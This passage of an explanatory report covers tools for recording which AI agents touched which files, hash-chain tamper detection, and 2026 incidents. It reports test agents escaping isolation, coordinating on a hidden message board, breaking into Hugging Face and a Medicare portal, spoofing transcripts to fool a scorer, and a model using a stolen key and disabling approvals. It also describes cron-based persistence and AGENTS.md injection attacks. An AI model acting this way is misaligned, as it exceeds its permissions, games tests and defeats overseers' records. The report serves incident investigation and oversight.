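The script in the monthly figures example would be a harder test. The model's reply contains "monthly.sh" but not the name of the workbook, so the reply can't be matched to the workbook by file name. If Python takes more than half a second to start and read its settings, it also opens the workbook too late to fall within the time window. Ancestry would still show that the agent's programs opened the workbook, but not which of several recent requests was responsible.

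### Following files after the agent has finished

Some effects of an agent's work occur after the agent has stopped. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and an entry for cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled tasks. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. Cron does not descend from the agent, so a recorder that follows only the agent's descendants misses this step, and the hour's delay is far outside AgentSight's time window.

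Agent-Warden handles delayed effects by marking files as well as processes. It applies four rules:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark and keeps it if someone renames the file.
- When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
- When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

The researchers tested these rules with a prepared task. An agent's script wrote a temporary file, a second program renamed it, and a monitoring script unrelated to the agent later read it under its new name. The researchers compared the result with Langfuse, which records what an agent's own software reports. Langfuse's trace ended with the agent, while Agent-Warden connected the later reading to the agent. The test succeeded in all 30 runs for each of two versions of the recorder on each of two computers.

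Those 120 runs repeated one scenario, and the researchers checked the results by hand for the links they expected. This is good evidence that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't show how often they create false links, and some are inevitable. If an agent writes a summary and an employee opens it in a word processor, the word processor receives the mark and passes it to every document she saves until she closes the program. The fourth rule can similarly mark a parent process that never used anything its child produced.

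In the paper's model, the mark is also just a yes or no. It shows that a monitored agent was somewhere in a file's history, but it alone doesn't identify the agent or the request. Agent-Warden does not record prompts.

AgentLoupe replaces the yes-or-no mark with a number for each request. It copies the decrypted conversation, as AgentSight does, and assigns a new number when it detects a new prompt. It then attaches that number to the processes, files and network connections involved in the work. In the cron test, AgentLoupe linked the attacker's connection to the conversation in which the agent had written the script.

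In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran a command its user had not asked for. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file but kept their numbers separate, because it gives each new prompt a new number with a pointer to the old one. This limits the problem Agent-Warden has with marks spreading.

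Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight would have missed both connections. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they did not compare the two systems on these attacks, which they leave to future work. They also acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe draws a false link or misses a real one.

### When two agents run at once

Wrong links matter most when several agents share a computer. Suppose one harness runs two agents, one sorting invoices and the other preparing an overtime report. Each has written a script called `summary.py` in its own folder. Every process they start descends from the same harness, so an investigator can't use that ancestry to tell which agent started which process.

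| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10:00.0 | Harness | The invoice agent runs `python summary.py` |
| 14:10:00.2 | Harness | The overtime agent runs `python summary.py` |
| 14:10:00.3 | Operating system | Process 501 starts: `python summary.py` |
| 14:10:00.5 | Operating system | Process 502 starts: `python summary.py` |
| 14:10:00.9 | Operating system | Process 501 opens payroll.xlsx |

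Process 501 belongs to the invoice agent, which had no reason to open the payroll workbook, but nothing in the table shows this. A recorder that links each new process to the most recent matching command would attribute process 501 to the overtime agent, because that agent's command was the last one before 501 started. This mistake would hide the one event worth investigating, because an overtime report needs payroll figures and opening the workbook would look normal.

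ExecWeave would leave the opening unattributed. After the harness logs a command, ExecWeave searches for a matching process for up to three seconds, stopping earlier if the harness logs a result or another command. It links the command to a process only if it finds exactly one match. The search for the invoice agent's command ends after 0.2 seconds without a match. The search for the overtime agent's command finds two matching processes, 501 and 502, so ExecWeave makes no link.

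Wong and Chen prefer this result because blaming one agent for what another did can do more damage than admitting a gap. An employer who sees "unknown" has a reason to look for more evidence, such as the text of the two scripts, but may end the investigation after a confident wrong answer. The disadvantage is that the rule will produce the most unknowns on busy computers, where attribution is most difficult. Wong and Chen tested it on event streams they constructed, so they cannot say how many commands it would leave unlinked in a normal working day.

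The rule can also link the wrong process without marking the link as uncertain. If the recorder misses process 502, process 501 becomes the only match, and ExecWeave links it to the overtime agent. Wong and Chen deliberately caused this kind of error by removing the true process from the data and leaving one similar process.

Such gaps are common with ExecWeave's portable recorder, which does not use eBPF. It takes repeated snapshots of the running processes and can miss any that start and end between two snapshots. It recorded 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none of 30 when it took one every half second. On Linux, ExecWeave can also use `strace`, a tool that lists a program's requests to the kernel. A row such as "process 501 opens payroll.xlsx" would require `strace`, because the portable recorder detects changes to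 files but not which process made them.

ExecWeave grades the strength of each link. An event that the kernel trace attributes to a process can receive an A, while an inferred link between a command and a process receives a D. A finding that relies on several links gets the grade of the weakest one.

A harness could avoid most of this guesswork by giving every program it starts the identifier of the tool call behind it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends this, noting that Linux does not automatically connect system events to an agent's actions. Without that identifier, the recorder has to infer which tool call caused an event, and none of the four systems has a measured error rate for these inferences in ordinary work.

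### How much recording slows a computer

The groups measured the slowdown more carefully than the accuracy, although they used different tasks and computers.

| Recorder | What the test measured | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Claude Code on three programming tasks, three runs each | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | Claude Code on three similar tasks, five runs each | 1.7% to 4.5% |
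| AgentLoupe | The same tasks as in the row above | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 rapid cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ExecWeave's portable recorder | Three file-heavy tasks without a model | 62% to 409% |

The recorder's overhead looks small in the first three rows because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Agent-Warden's figure is more impressive because its test had no such pauses. Differences of a percentage point or two mean little with so few runs; in one of Bao and colleagues' tests, a reduced version of AgentLoupe appeared to make the computer 0.1% faster.

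ExecWeave's 409% slowdown comes from a task that took 0.09 seconds without the recorder and 0.47 seconds with it, so much of the increase may be fixed startup time. But the longest task also took 62% longer, going from about 4.1 seconds to 6.7. A company would probably accept the eBPF recorders' overhead on every desktop, but might use a recorder like ExecWeave's only during an investigation.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

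A complete record of file openings is little use if someone can edit it afterwards. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short value. The same input always gives the same value, and with a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find a different input that gives that value.

In a hash chain, each entry's value depends on the entry itself and on the value before it:

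h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its chain value, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. To make the calculation easy to follow, this example uses a toy function H that adds its two inputs, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The starting value h(0) is 100, and a number stands for each entry. A forger could easily defeat this function, but it shows how a change to one entry spreads to later chain values.

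| Entry | Number | Original chain value | Value after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoices.csv | 21 | 477 | 477 |
| 2. Read payroll.xlsx | 58, altered to 15 | 795 | 204 |
| 3. Write summary.docx | 33 | 636 | 769 |
| 4. Send summary.docx | 45 | 197 | 118 |

The first value is 37 × (100 + 21) = 4,477, which leaves 477. The second is 37 × (477 + 58) = 19,795, which leaves 795.

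Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Read rates.xlsx", which has the number 15, but leaves the chain values alone. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 204 for entry 2 and finds 795 in the log. If the forger also replaces 795 with 204, the check fails at entry 3 instead. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later value. The log then ends in 118 and passes every check, so an auditor who has only the log can't detect the change, but one who wrote down the original final value, 197, on the day will notice that it is different.

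A secret key makes recalculation harder, because a forger without it cannot produce valid values. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials of a keyed chain with five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions from the middle and swapped entries. The check detected the tampering in every trial. But none of the trials removed entries from the end of the log, and a key does not protect the log from whoever holds it.

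The easiest way to shorten a chain is to remove entries from the end. If someone deletes entry 4, the log ends with entry 3 and the value 636, and everything that remains is correct. An auditor can discover the deletion only from a later value saved somewhere else. If the last value saved elsewhere was 636, from before the agent sent the file, the auditor can't tell that entry 4 was deleted.

A copy of the chain value cannot reveal an event that the recorder never captured. If the recorder had missed the opening of the payroll workbook, the log would contain only the other three entries, with the values 477, 870 and 855, and an outside copy of the final value, 855, would still match the log.

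An auditor needs a second record to find that omission, as with the unlogged email. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the harness's record in both directions, which exposes invented entries as well as missing ones. A kernel recorder could supply the second record for files, although it may have gaps of its own. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for both such a comparison and a chain value held by another party to test a claim that logs are "complete and tamper-proof".

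### Keeping the latest value somewhere else

The outside copy helps only if the person who might alter the log cannot also alter the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log that the operator controls may reveal tampering, but an outsider still has to trust the operator. A company investigating its own employee might accept a copy held by a separate department, but a customer in a dispute with the company probably would not.

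*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls and records agents' tool calls, makes its latest chain value available for this purpose, and operators can save it in a public log or in storage that blocks later changes. The system can also erase old content without breaking the chain, because the chain values depend on fingerprints of the content rather than on the encrypted content. A company could therefore delete salary data when its retention period ends and still show that an agent's action took place.

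In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and measured a fuller design for use in disputes between organisations. Each entry has fields for the action the agent proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Other fields identify the documents the agent used, the software version and any agent that delegated the task.

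The recorder chains the entries and divides them into batches, which contained 100 entries in the main test. It hashes the entries in each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets someone prove that an entry belongs to a batch by supplying about seven other hashes instead of all 100 entries. The recorder combines the batch's final value with that of the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain. The operator keeps the contents encrypted and can give an auditor the keys to three entries without revealing the rest.

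The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. In the "fork" test, they made two versions of the log with the same beginning, as a dishonest operator might to show different people different histories.

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With batches | With batches and published values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
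| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions everywhere except at the end of the log. In this design, each entry contains only the hash of the entry before it, so no hash in the log covers the last entry. In a fork, neither version of the log contains a broken link, so only the published value exposed the fork.

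Recording took about 48 millionths of a second per event, and each entry used 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, the operator could still change up to 100 seconds of activity without contradicting a published value. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

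The tampering tests used artificial logs, and the prices are projections from a test network. The mathematics of hash chains is well established, so the gaps in the design are a more serious limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the design does not aim for completeness. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an attacker who controls the computer can write false entries from then on. If an attacker cuts off the end of the log, the operator can recover the missing entries only from a copy on another machine.

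Sysdig claims that a rogue agent "cannot tamper with" its kernel-level record. Monitoring from the kernel protects the collection of events but not necessarily the file that holds them afterwards, so a buyer should ask where the company stores the record and who can delete it.

### Labels for doubtful file links

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe a research assistant that keeps a simpler record and runs on macOS and Windows as well as Linux. The application logs each tool call, together with the files the agent read or wrote and a fingerprint of their contents. Each link between a step and a file has one of three labels:

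- **Observed** means that the tool named the file, as a file-reading tool does, or that a comparison of the folder before and after a command showed a change.
- **Inferred** means that the comparison showed a change, but a neighbouring step could have caused it.
- **Declared** means that the model only asserted the link. The application never upgrades this label.

These labels would help a reader decide whether an agent produced a figure, but they are less useful for the payroll question. A script that only reads a workbook changes nothing in the folder, so the comparison produces no link. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that what a command did internally remains unknown.

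The comparison can also miss changes. It checks only each file's size and modification time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. It covers at most 20,000 files, and the application marks the step as incomplete if the folder contains more.

The agent has no tool for writing to this log. But the log is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the researcher's permissions, so a command could presumably alter it. Employees of the company that makes the product compared it with two other platforms, but they scored the files each platform delivered and did not test whether the labels were correct.

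### What system records leave out

As in the invoice example, a file-opening event does not show what the program read from the file. ExecWeave's `strace` recorder lists successful openings and whether each was for reading or writing, but not the data then read or written. Agent-Warden confirms that a program read at least some data, but doesn't capture the content. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy the conversation with the model, so they can show which text reached it, but not what a script read without passing it on.

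An event's absence from the record is also weak evidence that it didn't happen. Agent-Warden cannot detect access to memory-mapped files, which a program reads as if they were part of its own memory, or requests through io_uring, a newer Linux method for reading and writing. Its marks on files disappear when the computer restarts, and may disappear sooner if memory runs short. A recorder on a laptop cannot record what a remote service does, so if the agent asks a cloud connector to search the payroll folder, the laptop's record shows only the connection.

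System events do not show why an agent opened a file, and inferring a motive from the model's written reasoning has its own problems. AgentSight's second model generates an explanation, but this is one language model's interpretation of another's actions, not an established fact, even though it comes with a confidence score.

The records can be very large. AgentSight's test with six agents left 3,153 events after merging, and ExecWeave recorded more than 12 megabytes during a file-heavy run of less than seven seconds. Ordinary office work would produce less, but an investigator would still need software to search the records. A recorder that copies decrypted conversations also collects prompts, passwords and the contents of confidential files, so the company has to protect its records at least as carefully as the files.

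The four recorders were tested only on Linux, but most office desktops run Windows or macOS. ExecWeave's portable recorder works on both, but Wong and Chen have not measured its performance there. Security software can get process and file events from sources such as Event Tracing for Windows and Microsoft's Sysmon tool on Windows, and from Apple's Endpoint Security interface on macOS. A company would still have to connect those events to an agent's requests. Sysdig says its product does this on employees' workstations, but the Help Net Security article gives no figures for how many events the product misses or links to the wrong request.

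Cowork may be a partial exception, because its scripts run in a Linux virtual machine. If Anthropic's settings allowed it, an eBPF recorder inside that machine could in principle record what the scripts do, but not the reads made by Cowork's own file-reading tool.

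## How long AI developers took to learn what their own agents had done

An AI developer that runs its own agents has far better evidence about them than an employer has about an agent on a laptop. The developer controls the machines, stores the transcripts, and can usually read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which Cowork's session records leave out. Yet in 2026 OpenAI took nine days to trace one break-in to its own agents and almost eight weeks to discover another.

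Most of the agents in these incidents were being trained or tested, not used as office products. In the largest incident, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent on an employee's computer would do such things, but better evidence of how quickly a well-equipped organisation finds out.

### Four incidents and their dates

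| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Developer learned | Those affected were told | Public learned | Who noticed first, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI, from a review of its agents' past activity |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had noticed the attack itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face, by 13 July; first signal unknown |
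| Anthropic: breaches during tests | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
| Google: incident during a test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, when Google confirmed it | Unknown |

The last two rows give only an upper limit on how long each developer took to notice what its agents had done. Three to four months passed between Anthropic's first breaches and its disclosure, and three to five months between Google's test and its confirmation, but either company may have known for much of that time.

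The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents besides these four across the major AI companies.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal refused it some information, the agent got around the refusal and reached non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI was then reviewing its models' past activity because of the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the Medicare case might have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's records.

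Australian government systems did not detect the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the government. It wrote to an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, takes researchers' reports of security flaws. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI had been waiting for a fuller account, but if the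 main problem was deciding when to speak, better logging would not have shortened the wait by much.

OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. The government believed that no personal information was involved, but said its investigation was continuing. TechRadar reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, and that the files' contents were not public.

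Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). To judge that statement, an outsider would need to know which transcripts Anthropic searched and whether its method could have found the Medicare case in OpenAI's transcripts.

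### How OpenAI found itself behind the Hugging Face attack

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but many of them got round both restrictions. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

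Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Test agents had caused that activity, but it was not part of the Hugging Face attack.

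OpenAI recognised its own agents' work by comparing its evidence with Hugging Face's, after an alert about something else. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two in its response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and the same account with that service in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail of the case.

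OpenAI had already seen several signs of trouble. Since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, which they used as a message board. OpenAI's staff came across parts of this three times before the attack:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the response team on duty advised that the test need not stop.
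- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

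### What METR received

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and a colleague from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

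The investigators worked from two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, so the investigators first had to reassemble them. They identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 shorter messages, and estimated that the remaining entries would bring the total above 70,000. The other record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

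On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search left out many of the message board's users who didn't join the attack, so the investigators couldn't use the transcripts to work out what share did. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts of any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the board and found 1,196.

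The investigators then measured how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, which is rarely done in practice. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Some of the activity was missing because the agents' containers (the isolated environments in which they ran) had been reset, which erased recent activity from a transcript. The check worked because the board was a second record of the same events. The check covers only messages, so it doesn't show how many of the agents' other actions were missing.

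The transcripts also did not include a time for each action, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and nobody could read 1,300 of them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered repeated analyses and work on the message board.

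These analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how the investigators worded a question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents under investigation showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

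GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. They did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but no team of people could have finished the work in the time available.

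The investigation's terms also limited it. OpenAI set the period and agreed on seven questions. The investigators did not examine the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how OpenAI handled its investigation. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so other passages are paraphrased. The investigators write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting "extremely restrictive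 terms" and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The two reports published on 26 August differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

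METR's explanation fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they already had the answers. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they wanted details of the scorer in order to fool it. OpenAI's explanation still has some support, because agents also looked for test material on Hugging Face and downloaded private test data. With 700 agents, some may have wanted solutions and others information about the scorer.

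The distinction affects what would prevent another attack. Hiding the answers better would deter an agent trying to steal them, but not one that already has them and is trying to make its work look legitimate.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set it up to do so, and they could have received full marks by just submitting their flags. A list of files and network connections would not have revealed this false belief. Hugging Face had to work from the attacker's actions. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write its technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reports. He thought it was exploring what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. This describes the agent's behaviour but does not explain what it was trying to gain.

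### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts, like the plan that Gupta's agent stated in advance, is better evidence than a later explanation. But it may not mention everything that influenced the next action. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to work with other agents, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers on the board. An agent could act on a habit like this without mentioning it in its reasoning.

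A model might also write differently if it expected someone to read its reasoning. In the ExploitGym transcripts, agents openly discussed deceiving the scorer. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Agents that aimed to falsify the record of their actions showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so the models may not have learned to adjust it for a reader. This openness made the reasoning unusually informative, but an investigator can't count on it in another model.

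The reasoning can also be hard to understand because it is often abbreviated. The investigators marked some passages whose meaning they could only guess.

Investigators can test an explanation of an agent's behaviour by changing the situation and running the agent again. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, telling them at the start exactly how it worked should make them less likely to attack. The investigators could not run such a test on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

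Some evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' reasoning supports the view, shared by both reports, that agents turned to the message board when they could not solve their tasks in the intended way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. This evidence does not show what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face.

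Future investigators may learn less from models' written reasoning. OpenAI said in 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had become harder to monitor.

### Transcripts that did not match what ran

Agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

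OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding. One possible explanation is that the harness received false information, which the log then recorded accurately. Neither report discusses the difference.

The investigators found only small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the steps that set them up. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out, since a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. As in Dai and colleagues' test, a hash chain would not have exposed the false entries. A recorder in the kernel might have shown which command really ran. But some agents had gained administrator control of the machine outside their container, so even that record might not have been reliable.

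The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, partly because the agents had little reason to.

### Missing records and unread records

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, learned much faster what agents had done in its own tests in July. It examined 122 runs within days and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. The small number of runs must have helped. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, many of which ran for days. At METR's rough cost of $300 per transcript, analysing 20,000 transcripts would cost about $6 million.

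Some gaps in the OpenAI cases arose because there was no record. Container resets erased parts of the transcripts, and some agents exchanged files through outside services that the copy of the message board did not include. Repairs can also remove evidence. When OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July, the new version started without the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

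However, missing records do not explain the long delays. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own past activity, so it had some record of the breach during the 54 days before anyone recognised it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on its employees' coding agents. Agents in research tests also wrote down their plans in plain language, but OpenAI did not routinely read them.

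The warnings of May, June and July were different because people had read them. On 27 June staff identified the message board and the test behind it. Either they did not understand how serious this was, or no rule required them to stop the test. More detailed logs would not necessarily have led them to stop it.

An organisation therefore needs to know which problem it has before it chooses a remedy. If the evidence does not exist, a new recording tool helps. If nobody reads the transcripts, the organisation has to pay for people or software to examine them. If staff read an alert but set it aside, they need clearer authority to stop the agent.

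### What has changed since

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and intends to cover every case where a model can use tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule directly addresses the decision of 27 June by making uncertainty a reason to stop.

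OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and it does not give a false alarm rate. Staff who receive many false alarms every day may start dismissing real alarms. The system also relies on reasoning that people and software can understand, so it may work less well with a model like Astra.

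The company has also added sensors on individual machines and is building tools that can stop a whole category of tests at once. It is drawing up rules on which teams must respond to an incident and who may halt the work. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

Kwon promised the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately and keep them informed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches and was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. According to an earlier Bot Mutiny headline, reviewing the agents' activity cost more than $500,000 a day. By 10 October, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth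 government website.

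## What tests and a clean record can show before access is granted

Before giving an agent access to its files, an organisation can look at the rates of harmful behaviour that developers and outside testers have measured, and it can run its own trial. The two most important risks for files are that the agent will delete, change or disclose something without authority, and that a prompt injection in a document will redirect it.

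### Unwanted actions in simulated office work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes a test in which OpenAI gave its models office-style tasks in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions made mistakes easy, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without its default confirmation policy, which specifies when the model must stop and ask the user.

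| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data out without permission) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

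Some categories have higher rates than the overall figure, presumably because OpenAI calculated each rate only from the tasks where that outcome was possible. Astra took no destructive actions, but it sent out data in more than 4% of runs, and the confirmation policy did not reduce that. A backup can't reverse the harm that remained. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. The card doesn't give the number of runs, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the 0.0% rate for destructive actions.

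In another test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, removed the agent's final turn from each conversation, and had the new model produce that turn instead. A language model simulated the results of tool calls. OpenAI's monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading sensitive files to an unapproved service. Astra received 34 flags at that level (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Neither model received a level 4 flag.

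At Astra's rate, a firm with 10,000 such tasks a day would get about six serious flags daily. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's engineers don't do typical office work and the test covered only one turn of each conversation. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper to monitor code checks, gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. A user who looked only at the finished work might not have noticed either problem.

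Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Its written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The suspicions Astra wrote down therefore don't explain the improvement, though a model could recognise a test without writing about it.

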